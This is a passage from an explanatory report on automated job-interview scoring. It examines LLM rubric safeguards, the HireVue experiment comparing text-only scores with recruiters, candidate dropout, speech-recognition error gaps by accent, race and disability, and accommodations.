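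The simplest method Alsayed tested advances any candidate who averages 3 or more, so both versions would pass. Alsayed's alternative labels the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. A candidate fails on any clear negative evidence, advances with positive evidence on all three criteria, and is otherwise deferred. Under this method, the original answer would be deferred so that someone could ask the designer about colleagues, and the new answer would fail.

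Two further safeguards make the system more cautious. One checks that any quotation the model uses as evidence appears in the answer. The other compares three wordings of the same answer and defers all three unless they lead to the same decision. This might help because the model's decision can change with the wording. In an early test, it advanced one wording of a conversation about duplicate orders and rejected the other two.

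The final test used 216 answers that a language model wrote about software engineering, customer support and operations. AI also made nearly all the reference decisions, so "disagreement" here means disagreement with another AI judgment.

| Method | Decided | Deferred | Disagreed with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 154 | 62 | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence labels | 200 | 16 | 9 (4.5%) |
| Labels and quotation check | 195 | 21 | 8 (4.1%) |
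| Labels, quotation check and three wordings | 184 | 32 | 7 (3.8%) |

Simple averaging deferred 62 answers, while the reference called for only 22 deferrals. It looks most accurate because it left the hard cases undecided. The evidence labels allowed 46 more decisions but produced six more disagreements with the reference. Seven of their nine disagreements involved answers that the language model had written to lack evidence, and in six of those the system advanced a candidate when the reference did not. So the system sometimes counted missing evidence in a candidate's favor, even though it had a category for missing evidence.

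Comparing results across wordings deferred 11 more answers than the quotation check alone, but ten of those decisions had already agreed with the reference. In each of the five groups involved, two wordings had led to "advance" and the third to "defer", so the one "defer" caused the other two answers to be deferred as well. The comparison did better in an earlier round of 216 answers, where 11 of its 26 extra deferrals caught a disagreement.

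Deferrals also add up over an interview. If each answer had the same independent chance of deferral as in the final test, about 55% of candidates would have at least one answer deferred in a five-question interview with all the safeguards, and about 32% with evidence labels alone. Real rates could be quite different, since a third of the test answers were deliberately incomplete. Each deferral takes up recruiters' time, which the employer bought the software to save.

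What happens to deferred candidates matters more than the exact rate. Alsayed points out that a deferral isn't human oversight unless somebody is responsible for getting more evidence and reassessing the candidate. An employer with 50 clear passes and five vacancies has little reason to do that. It can leave deferred candidates waiting until the jobs are filled, in which case the missing evidence counts against them after all.

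### Embellished and AI-written answers

All these scores depend on the candidate's own account. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes research by Lakhiwal in which candidates embellished a good deal when they expected an AI evaluator. The AI scored people who stretched the truth as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators who saw the videos generally marked the embellishers down and gave their highest ratings to people who seemed more authentic.

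Whether someone seems authentic depends on their delivery, so human evaluators may also penalise honest people with an unusual manner. But the software's leniency gives embellishers a disproportionate share of the places. Suppose a fifth of candidates embellish, and this raises their scores by half a standard deviation. If the pass mark admits a tenth of the honest candidates, about 22% of the embellishers would pass, and they would take about 35% of the places.

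Employers can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by explaining how the AI will evaluate the interview, which curbed exaggeration in Lakhiwal's research. Candidates who don't know how the software scores them apparently mention everything they can think of, so keeping the scoring secret is a poor defence against gaming.

AI-written answers are harder to deal with because the candidate may contribute almost nothing. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* describes applicants using tools that generate responses during the interview, and treats candidates' use of AI as an expected part of hiring in 2026. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) had already warned, in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, that applicants could use language models to score above their real ability on tests taken at home.

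Text-only scoring is particularly vulnerable to candidates who read generated answers aloud. They may pause while the answer loads, follow the lines with their eyes and speak in an even, reading voice, but the scorer receives only a fluent, well-organised transcript. Adding the recording wouldn't settle whether an answer was generated, because a nervous candidate using their own notes can look and sound the same. Typed chat provides even less evidence, since a pasted answer can be identical to a carefully written one.

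The published validity figures may also be out of date for this reason. Liff and colleagues first presented parts of their work at a conference in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year, so their validity figure of 0.24 probably comes largely from people who composed their own answers. If strong and weak candidates now submit equally polished stories, it will be harder to tell them apart by their words, even if the software agrees with human raters as closely as before. An employer could find this out only by comparing recent scores with the performance of recent hires.

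## How do transcript scores compare with those of recruiters who watched or listened?

The hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, because a text-only tool and professional recruiters scored the same interviews. The trial's registration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (Avery, 2024), confirms that the platform was HireVue. One worry about older validity figures is that they come from people who wrote their own answers. That worry applies less here, because the interviews date from 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers are academics with Australian government research funding, not HireVue employees.

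Applicants for programming, web design and content-creation jobs sent a résumé and a short form. They were then told by email they had passed the first screening, and their next step was chosen at random. Of the 3,296 applicants, 2,535 were invited to an asynchronous interview and 94 to a live Zoom interview, in which a person read out the same kind of standard questions. The other 667 only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested.

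Four experienced recruiters from an international recruitment firm scored the 1,019 asynchronous interviews in the main sample by watching the videos or listening to the audio. They used HireVue's rubric and rated the same competencies as the tool. They didn't know that software was scoring the same people, or that they were taking part in an experiment. About a year after the candidates applied, the researchers searched for them on LinkedIn and found roughly 80%.

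### How far the scores agreed

The tool's scores correlated with the recruiters' at 0.43. All four recruiters scored the same random 100 candidates, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, two recruiters who each picked their top quarter would have about 58% of their picks in common. A recruiter and the tool would have about 44% in common, and two random lists would have 25%.

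The recruiters' inconsistency explains only part of this. Correcting for it raises the correlation with the tool to 0.43 ÷ √0.66, or about 0.53. The tool's scores also contain some noise, but probably not enough to explain the rest, so the tool and the recruiters were measuring somewhat different things.

HireVue's models had agreed much better (0.66 for a single competency) with the company's own raters, who were told to judge only content, than with the outside recruiters. The recruiters may have given more weight to delivery or had a different idea of a good answer.

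### Who made the shortlists

Women scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than men on the tool, while the recruiters put men ahead by 0.11, a gap small enough to be chance. Candidates from underrepresented minorities, nearly all of them Black or Hispanic, scored 0.19 higher than White and Asian candidates on the tool and 0.14 lower with the recruiters. These differences changed who would have reached a shortlist:

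| Group | Share of everyone scored | Tool's top quarter | Recruiters' top quarter | Tool's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 48.1% | 62.9% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32.4% | 37.4% | 30.3% | 42.0% |

Avery and colleagues also compare the top tenth of candidates as scored by the tool and by the recruiters. Men made up 42.2% of the tool's top tenth and 62.9% of the recruiters'. But the recruiters gave so many candidates identical scores that their "top tenth" is the same list as their top quarter, and contains about a quarter of the candidates. It is fairer to compare the two top quarters, where the difference in the share of men is about 15 percentage points instead of 21.

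The tool's shortlist raises a warning of possible bias against men under the four-fifths rule. The figures imply that men reached its top quarter at about 0.65 times the rate of women, and its top tenth at about 0.51 times. Women reached the recruiters' top quarter at 0.84 times the rate of men, which satisfies the rule. So the tool's list is more diverse than the recruiters' in a field where women are scarce, but using it could still expose an employer to a discrimination claim.

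But the rule applies to each job separately, and these lists combine three jobs with very different applicants. Women made up 21% of applicants for the programming job and 71% of those for the content creation job. Combined figures can hide or exaggerate a problem in a particular job. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications screened with game-based tests from the vendor pymetrics. Overall selection rates satisfied the four-fifths rule for every racial group, but about one in ten positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

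Some of the gap between men's and women's scores from the tool reflects other differences between the people who applied. When Avery and colleagues controlled for applicants' characteristics, the gap fell from 0.19 to 0.10 points on the five-point scale. The minority candidates' advantage barely changed, falling from 0.14 to 0.12, and their disadvantage with the recruiters also barely changed. HireVue's training penalises group differences only among the people in the training data, so it can't guarantee equal averages among new applicants.

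These results don't show which scores were fairer. Women may have given better answers that the recruiters undervalued, or the tool may have given higher scores for a way of talking that is more common among women and has little to do with the job. To tell which, researchers would need some measure of the candidates other than the two sets of scores.

### Who found a new job

The researchers used three such measures, all from LinkedIn. The main one was whether a candidate had a new job title or employer a year later, as about 44% did. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome changes when a score is one standard deviation higher. The last column shows the difference between the tool's and the recruiters' figures when one regression includes both scores.

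| Outcome after a year | Tool | Recruiters | Difference with both included |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | 5.8 |
| Employed, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 | +1.2 | 10.8 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | 11.8 |

On the main measure, about 53% of the candidates in the tool's top quarter found a new job, compared with about 49% in the recruiters' top quarter and 44% in a random quarter.

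Avery and colleagues describe the tool's scores as generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters'. For new jobs, the ratio is a little under two when each score is used alone, and the evidence for any difference is fairly weak. If the tool and the recruiters were equally good, chance would produce a difference of at least 5.8 points in either direction about 8% of the time. The corresponding probability for the unemployed group is about 5%. The statistical evidence is much stronger for seniority, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. The link between the tool's scores and seniority also weakens, and is only weakly significant, once they control for factors such as years of experience. People with senior jobs have stories about leading teams, so a transcript may partly repeat the résumé.

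The tool's score explains only 2.0% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' score only 0.6%. The two together also explain 2.0%, so an employer that already had the tool's score would have learned almost nothing more about this outcome from the recruiters. Software that scored only the résumés did about as well as the recruiters, and adding its score to the other two raised the share explained to 3.0%.

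A new job is also a rough measure of a candidate's quality. Someone who lost a good job and took a worse one counts as a success, while someone who turned down three offers and stayed in their current job counts as a failure. Some people don't update their LinkedIn profiles, although the results were similar among those who had recently been active on the site. Nobody measured how well the candidates did their new jobs. The tool's scores had a correlation of about 0.14 with finding a new job. HireVue's correlation of 0.24 with job performance remains more relevant to an employer, although the company has a commercial interest in that figure.

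The tool may have had an unfair advantage on this test. According to a figure cited by Bommasani and colleagues, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms in 2023. Some of the candidates probably applied to other employers that used the same tool, and if it scored them highly there too, it helped produce the outcome it was meant to predict. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied for ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would produce and suggests that such effects are real. Nobody knows how many of the new jobs in the experiment involved a HireVue score.

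The recruiters had an advantage too, because they could hear or see the candidates, as most employers do before making an offer. If a warm manner helps people get hired, whether or not it helps them work, recruiters who noticed it should have been better than the transcript scores at predicting who would find a job. They weren't, which makes the result more impressive than the small percentages suggest.

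The careers also provide a rough check on the gap between men and women. The regressions imply that about 46% of men and 40% of women with an average score from the tool found a new job, compared with 45% and 42% of those with an average score from the recruiters. We would expect this pattern if the tool had overrated women. But a gap of six points among fewer than 800 people could easily be chance, and employers who prefer men would produce the same pattern even if the tool had rated everyone perfectly.

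Avery and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the scores predicted new jobs for men and women, or for minority and other candidates. This is weak reassurance for minority candidates, because a one-point higher score from the tool raised the estimated chance of a new job by 6 percentage points for them and 11.5 for everyone else, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference is real.

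### Why the recruiters predicted less

The recruiters' scores for the second to fifth answers each correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first. The tool's equivalent correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. Each extra answer improved how well the tool's scores predicted who would find a new job, while the recruiters' scores for later answers added almost nothing to the prediction.

Avery and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which a first impression pulls later judgments towards it. But the recruiters' scores for the later answers correlated with each other at above 0.83, so the first answer doesn't seem to have had any special influence. A general impression of the person would explain the figures at least as well, since the voice and face are the same in all five answers and a recruiter who likes them in one will tend to like them in the others. The tool scores each transcript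 separately, so its score for one answer can't affect its score for the next.

Recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, in random order. Their scores were low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening. The tool's scores for the same interviews stayed level, so the candidates scored later in the day weren't better. The scores recruiters gave later in the day were also worse at predicting who would find a job. A candidate could therefore gain or lose a place on a shortlist because of when a recruiter scored the interview.

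Recruiters also bunched their scores, with nearly half falling between 3 and 4 out of 5. The tool's scores spread out in a rough bell curve. The recruiters who used more of the scale seemed to predict careers better, although four people are far too few to establish that.

An employer might hope to fix all this by averaging several recruiters, but the numbers suggest that it wouldn't be enough. One recruiter's score correlated with finding a new job at about 0.08. Averaging four would raise that to about 0.09, and an unlimited panel would get only to 0.08 ÷ √0.66, or about 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the tool. Averaging removes the quirks of individual recruiters but not the habits they share. (The margin of error on each of these correlations is about 0.07, so the order could still be wrong.)

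### A different channel or a different judge?

The experiment can't show that voices and faces misled the recruiters, because the tool differed from them in how it judged as well as in what it received. The tool scored only the words, using fixed weights learned from a very large set of ratings. Each recruiter heard the candidates and often saw them, but also got tired and had personal preferences. A consistent formula might have outperformed the same four recruiters even if they had read transcripts instead.

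The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving the recruiters transcripts of some interviews and recordings of others. If the recruiters had predicted better from transcripts, the recordings would have been the problem. If they had predicted no better, the tool's advantage would lie in how it scores. The researchers could also have tested a version of the tool that received the voice as well as the words.

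Applicants were randomly assigned to record audio or video, so the recruiters only heard some candidates and both saw and heard others. If faces distract recruiters, their scores should have predicted careers better for the audio recordings. Avery and colleagues don't report the recruiters' scores or predictions separately for the two formats, although they have the data.

Even that comparison would probably have been inconclusive. With the sample split in half, the difference between formats would have a margin of error of about 6.7 percentage points. The recruiters' effect was only 3.9 points, so the comparison could have detected only a large benefit or harm from seeing the candidate. It also wouldn't measure what hearing the voice adds, because the recruiters heard every candidate.

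The choice of recruiters also limits the comparison. The published margins of error account for chance in which candidates applied, but not in which four recruiters the firm supplied. The recruiters were paid a fixed wage and would never work with anyone they picked. A hiring manager who knows the job and has to work with the person hired might judge candidates better, or might only feel more confident.

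### Applicants who never finished

Only 40% of the people invited to an asynchronous (recorded) interview completed it, compared with 68% for the live interview. In the group that just had to click a link, 85% continued. By adding the recorded interview, the employer therefore lost about half of the applicants who would otherwise have stayed.

The figure for live interviews is the least certain, because only 94 people were invited to one. Two earlier summaries of the experiment, *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology* and *Who is Deterred by Automated Screening Tools?*, report that live interviews lost 9% of those who would have continued, while the 2026 paper reports 20%. Recorded interviews lost a much larger share than either figure.

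Strong applicants were about as likely as others to drop out when asked for a recorded interview, which makes losing half the applicants a more serious problem. Among people whose résumés scored in the top tenth, 92% continued when they only had to click, and 44% completed a recorded interview, about the same proportional loss as in the whole group. People with at least 14 years of experience dropped out slightly more often, with 36% finishing.

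Women were as likely as men to click the link to a recorded interview but 5 percentage points less likely to complete it, which made the resulting pool about 5 points more male. The tool's higher scores for women more than offset this. Men made up roughly 54% of the people who clicked the link and 48% of the tool's top quarter. When recruiters did the scoring, their scores increased the share of men further, to 63% of the top quarter.

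Telling applicants that AI would assess them made little difference to completion, which was 3 percentage points lower than when the invitation mentioned the hiring team. That gap could be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Requiring video makes little sense for an employer that uses a text-only tool, because the employer loses about one in seven of the people who would have finished an audio interview, and the tool never receives the images.

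To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed one of the job advertisements to 606 people with suitable skills who said they would apply. Half then read an invitation to a recorded video interview, and half read an invitation to a live online one. The average likelihood of completing the interview, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 8.0 for the recorded interview and 8.8 for the live one.

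The two groups expected similar pay, working conditions and effort. But people invited to the recorded interview guessed that 35% of applicants had got the same invitation, while those invited to the live interview guessed 21%. The recorded group also rated the process as less fair (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). Once the researchers took beliefs like these into account, the type of interview no longer made a significant difference. Discomfort with new technology didn't significantly predict who would drop out.

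The evidence about competition is stronger than the evidence about fairness, because the researchers also varied competition directly. People told that the employer had invited 75% of applicants put their likelihood of finishing at 6.5, while those told 3% put it at 8.5. Perceived fairness was only correlated with willingness to finish, and people who dislike an interview for some other reason may also call it unfair. All the answers were about a hypothetical invitation, which takes no effort to accept.

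If applicants are reacting to the competition, many of them are judging it correctly, because an employer that invites nearly everyone gives each person only a small chance of a job for the same preparation. Avery and colleagues suggest selecting more strictly before the interview and telling applicants so. More of those invited would probably finish, but employers would be making the first cut by résumé, and the chance to hear from applicants with unimpressive résumés is one of the better reasons to automate interviews.

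## Who is misheard when speech becomes text?

A recruiter who misses a word in a recorded answer can replay it, but a text-only tool has only the transcript. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, transcription mistakes could therefore affect the tool's scores but not the recruiters'. If speech recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, a text-only tool can still penalise people for their accents.

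*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains that speech recognition software works out which sounds a person made and then picks the most probable words to match them. When the pronunciation is unfamiliar, these words may form a fluent sentence that the speaker never said, and the scorer cannot detect the error from the transcript alone.

### Counting the errors

The usual measure is the word error rate:

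word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a web designer with an accent that softens the final "t" says these 20 words:

> I told the client we can't add the feature by Friday, but we can still launch the form on time.

The software produces this transcript:

> I told the client we can add the feature by Friday, but we can still launch form on time.

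The transcript has one wrong word ("can" for "can't") and one missing word ("the"), so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 20, or 10%. Both errors count the same, although the missing "the" does no harm and the wrong word makes a designer who refused an unrealistic request appear to have agreed to it.

The effect of the serious error depends on the scorer. In a "bag of words" like the one in the hiring experiment, "can" gets a 1 anyway because it appears later in the sentence, so the only possible change is "can't" dropping from 1 to 0. If a language model is assessing whether the designer managed the client's expectations, the error could reverse its assessment.

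### Error rates by accent, dialect, age and first language

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech-to-text systems, which got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong on average, compared with 19% of White speakers' words. According to Stanford News (2020), the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and in fewer than 2% of those from White speakers.

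Current software makes far fewer errors, but large gaps remain. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two collections of recordings. In Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud and reported their own accents. In Fair-Speech, people in the United States all read the same prompts. The table shows word error rates for three of the models.

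| Speakers | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Canary-Qwen-2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common Voice** | | | |
| US accent | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| English accent (England) | 7.7% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Indian accent | 19.0% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| African accent | 13.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| **Fair-Speech** | | | |
| White | 9.4% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Black | 10.2% | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Aged 18 to 22 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
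| Aged 46 to 65 | 11.4% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the transcript of a 200-word answer would contain about 17 errors for the average Black speaker and six for the average White speaker. The gap in percentage points is much smaller than in 2020, but the ratio of Black to White speakers' error rates is larger (3.0 compared with 1.8). Koenecke and colleagues used interviews in the 2020 study, whereas these speakers read a prompt, which is easier to transcribe. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* reports that the best system's error rate is about 2% for read speech and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech, so job interviews probably produce more errors than the table suggests.

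The effect of age depends on the software. Whisper made more than twice as many errors with the oldest Fair-Speech group as with the youngest, while Qwen3 made slightly fewer with the oldest. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) warns that the age groups in Fair-Speech are probably poorly balanced, because people aged 31 to 45 had the highest overall error rate for no obvious reason. Other research more often finds a disadvantage for older people. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study that found error rates of 15% to 34% even among older adults with no impairment.

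Fair-Speech is also a poor guide to how first language affects accuracy. Whisper-large-v3 had a higher error rate for native English speakers (8.2%) than for native Mandarin speakers (3.8%), but Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the high proportion of Black and Native American people in the first group. Most of the other first-language groups are too small to compare. A study reviewed in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that speech recognition worked less well for non-native speakers whose first language was tonal, meaning that pitch distinguishes one word from another.

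### Have better recognisers solved the problem?

A low average can hide a high error rate for a small group. If a system gets 5% of words wrong for 95% of candidates and 25% wrong for the rest, its average error rate is 6%. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites Microsoft's rule of thumb that an error rate of 5% to 10% is good quality and ready to use. The system would meet that standard even though it gets a quarter of the words wrong for one candidate in 20.

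An upgrade can also lower the average error rate while raising it for one group. Whisper-large-v3 had a lower overall error rate on Common Voice than the smaller Whisper-medium (11.0% against 12.6%), but a higher one on Indian accents (19.0% against 13.2%). About half of the larger model's errors on Indian accents were added words. Some were phrases repeated in a loop, and a few replaced the speaker's meaning. "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" was transcribed as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", a sentence a scorer would have no reason to doubt.

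*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for a longer trend by testing 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. On one set, a system Meta released in 2023 had an error rate 65 percentage points higher for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, than an earlier system did.

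These results probably overstate the problem for employers. Picking the worst of up to 22 accents guarantees a large gap, and with only 16 systems, a moderate improvement over time could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Some of the systems, including Meta's, were built to cover very many languages, and an interview company could choose one that does better in English. But the study is good evidence that a newer system isn't necessarily better for everyone. A vendor that changes its speech recognition needs to test the new version on the accents of the people who apply.

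It also needs to test ordinary recording conditions. When Ginjala and colleagues added background noise, Qwen3's error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. Silence raised error rates in other models. Adding silence a quarter as long as the recording multiplied the smallest Whisper model's error rate for African accents by 4.2 but hardly changed its rate for Canadian accents. A pause to think can therefore add words to the transcript that the candidate never said.

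### Do wrong words lead to wrong scores?

The most direct evidence is reassuring. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They obtained one human and four automatic transcripts of the interviews, then trained and tested scoring models on the different versions. They compared people who spoke English as a second language with other speakers, people of colour (and, separately, Black people) with White people, and men with women.

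The commercial speech recognition services were significantly less accurate for one group in nearly all of these comparisons, though the size of the gap varied by service. Hickman and colleagues then tested whether the models' scores tracked the observed scores equally well in each group, and whether the models widened or narrowed the difference between the groups' averages. They found no meaningful bias of either kind.

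This makes sense if scores depend on many words spread over long answers. Losing one "the" or even one "can't" would then change little, and a model trained on automatic transcripts can learn to rely on words that are usually transcribed correctly. The result from Avery and colleagues is also consistent with this, since minority candidates scored higher than others on the text-only tool. Transcription errors may have lowered their scores, but not by enough to put them below those of other candidates.

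A group average can still hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 2% of a group get garbled transcripts that lower their scores by 1.5 standard deviations. The group's average falls by 0.03 standard deviations, which would be very hard to detect, but those candidates have almost no chance of reaching a shortlist.

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, found a case in which errors did affect scores. They studied software that gives maths tutors feedback by counting useful "talk moves", such as asking a student to explain their reasoning. Whisper transcribed the sessions, and a RoBERTa model, the same type of language model HireVue uses, classified each remark. Whisper's word error rate was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for White tutors.

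| Share of remarks that contained a talk move | White tutors | Black tutors |
|---|---|---|
| According to human coders | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| According to the model, from human transcripts | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| According to the model, from Whisper transcripts | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The model gave Black tutors a lead of about three percentage points when it used human transcripts, but the lead almost vanished when it used Whisper's transcripts of the same remarks. The comparison involved only 13 tutors from each group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but nothing except the transcripts changed.

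The two studies differ in ways that probably explain the results. The tutoring sessions had very high error rates, and the model had to classify each remark separately, often from just a few words. An interview score draws on several answers of up to two minutes, so errors have more chance to average out. Training on automatic transcripts is less likely to explain the results. When Ezema and colleagues trained their classifier on both human and automatic transcripts, the accuracy gap shrank only modestly. Retraining Whisper on equal amounts of Black and White tutors' speech worked better, cutting the error rate in the sessions used for this test from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for White tutors.

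Both studies used trained models rather than a general-purpose language model with a rubric. If a rubric requires specific evidence, one wrong word in the relevant sentence could matter more, so the reassuring result may not apply to these newer systems.

Transcription errors can also lower everyone's scores while barely changing their ranking. In *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults*, uncorrected transcripts lowered the average score on every task, yet scores on all but one task correlated at 0.93 or above with those from corrected transcripts. An equal drop would be harmless, but a high correlation can't rule out a larger drop for one group. If errors lower one group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations more than another's, and the pass mark admits a tenth of the other group, the first group loses about one in six of its places.

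### Stammering, deafness and other speech disabilities

*EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports that speech recognition is consistently less accurate for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Developers train most commercial systems on fluent speech from people without disabilities, so the systems make more errors when rhythm, articulation or intonation differs. They may drop small words or add whole phrases the speaker never said. Systems trained this way should also be less accurate for people with dysarthria, whose speech is slurred or weak because they have difficulty controlling their speech muscles.

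Stammering can involve blocks (getting stuck on a word), drawn-out sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections such as "um". *STEAMROLLER* (2026) notes that each causes different problems for speech recognition. Even in ordinary conversation, the software in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026) was only 30% to 56% accurate on repeated or broken-off words, but 73% to 78% accurate on repeated or broken-off phrases.

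Some of these errors are harmless. If a candidate says "I, I, I called them" and the software writes "I called them", the two missing words raise the word error rate, but the transcript is arguably a fairer record of the answer. Invented text is much worse, and according to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), systems produce it more often for people who stutter and people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. The paper therefore recommends measuring how often a system invents text and how often that text is harmful, as well as counting wrong words.

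Stamma, a British charity for people who stammer, says in *Inclusive Interviews* (2025) that many interviewers unfairly rate people who stammer lower than fluent speakers. A perfect transcript could help by hiding the sound of a stammer, but it would still show its effects on what people say. Stamma explains that some people replace difficult words with others, or say less than they would like. An interviewer who knows about the stammer can allow for a roundabout answer, but a text-only scorer has no information that would explain it.

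Some candidates speak through a device that reads aloud the words they type or select. The interview software then turns the sound back into text. Each conversion takes time or risks errors, although the candidate started with a correct written answer.

### Time limits and silence detection

Time limits can disadvantage candidates more than transcription errors do. If stuttering blocks take up a third of a two-minute answer, a candidate who could otherwise say 300 words has time for only 200. They would need three minutes to say all 300. Someone who composes 15 words a minute on a speech device would manage 30 words in two minutes.

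Live voice agents can also interrupt candidates. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes how many agents decide that a speaker has finished once silence lasts for a set time. A short limit cuts people off, while a long one slows every exchange. In recordings of Turkish conversation, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that an agent had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to avoid interrupting more than 10% of the pauses within turns. Even then, a candidate who pauses ten times in an answer would have about a 65% chance of being interrupted at least once, if the pauses are independent. A candidate whose stutter often causes blocks of several seconds would be interrupted far more.

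Being cut off was one of the main complaints about voice assistants in Apple's survey of 61 people who stutter. Software that considers the words as well as the sound can better judge when a speaker has finished, because "we cut the" is clearly unfinished however long the silence lasts. In *TurnBench* (2026), detectors that relied only on sound were too quick to end a turn, while those that used language kept false alarms within the set limit. But in the Turkish study, using the words shortened the necessary wait by only about a tenth of a second.

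Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, asked 19 disabled job seekers in the United States about AI interviews. Nine had experienced one, and all 19 viewed them negatively. Many of their objections were to the scoring of faces and voices, which the researchers had described to them, and these objections don't apply to text-only systems. But some participants also objected to strict time limits and to having nobody to ask when a question was unclear. One participant with dyslexia contrasted this with an interview in which human interviewers sent the questions in advance, left five minutes between them and allowed breaks.

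### Accommodations

An accommodation is a change to the hiring process or the job that gives a disabled person an equal opportunity without being unduly difficult for the employer, according to AFB's *Working with the Machine* (2026), a report from the American Foundation for the Blind. Each of the problems above needs a different change:

| Problem | Possible accommodation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
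| The software mishears the candidate | Someone corrects the transcript before scoring | Slow if there are many errors |
| The software can't follow the candidate's speech | Typed answers | The scoring model may have learned only from spoken ones |
| The candidate runs out of time | Extra time, or questions in advance | The employer must know how much is enough |
| A voice agent interrupts | A button to press when finished | The vendor has to build it |
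| The candidate needs a question explained | A human interviewer | Voice and appearance can affect the rating again |

Typing answers is the simplest solution for many people because it avoids speech recognition. Stamma suggests letting candidates switch between speaking and writing. Typed answers tend to be tidier than spoken ones, so the employer should check that the scores are comparable.

A human reviewer who listens to the recording and gives a new score may react to the accent or stammer. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* describes evidence that human assessors can be biased against accents. A reviewer who only corrects the transcript and sends it back for the usual scoring fixes the mishearing without letting the voice affect the score. Correction takes more work when the transcript has many errors. *The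 AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites research showing that, at an error rate of 30%, correcting a transcript is no faster than typing one from scratch.

Candidates can't ask for a correction if they never see the transcript. They may also be reluctant to disclose a disability, and participants in Kameswaran and colleagues' study saw disclosure as a personal decision. Someone with a strong accent may have no disability to disclose. An employer could avoid these problems by showing every candidate the transcript next to the recording and letting them mark mistakes before scoring. Someone would have to check the changes against the recording, because candidates could otherwise improve their answers as well as correct the transcript.

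## Does a transcript still reveal who is speaking?

Even after a candidate has corrected every mistake in the transcript and the employer has deleted the candidate's name, the words can still indicate the candidate's nationality, class, gender or age. Those clues can affect a scoring model's output without anyone intending it.

### What the words give away

Vocabulary is often the plainest clue. An Indian web designer might say "we preponed the demo and I did the needful", while a British one might describe the same work as "we brought the demo forward and I sorted it out". Grammar can reveal just as much. According to *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, many speakers of Slavic languages leave out "the" and "an" in English because their own languages have no articles. Native speakers also use a larger and more varied stock of ready-made phrases, at least in writing, as *Style over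 Substance?* (2026) notes.

Candidates also mention personal details. "When I came back from maternity leave" reveals gender, "after my national service" narrows down nationality, and "we still faxed the drawings" suggests age. These details are often part of the story, so an employer can't always delete them without damaging the answer.

Social class is harder to detect. *The AI Gap* (2025) compared how people from different classes word their requests to chatbots. Upper-class users wrote shorter requests in slightly more abstract language, with an average concreteness score of 2.57, against 2.66 for lower-class users. That difference is too small to identify any one person's class, but a scoring model can combine hundreds of small differences.

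People also differ in how directly they speak and how they organise a story. Many rubrics reward an answer that describes the situation, the task, the candidate's actions and the result. Someone who has learned to explain the background at length, or to credit the team before mentioning their own part, can include the same facts and still fit the rubric less well.

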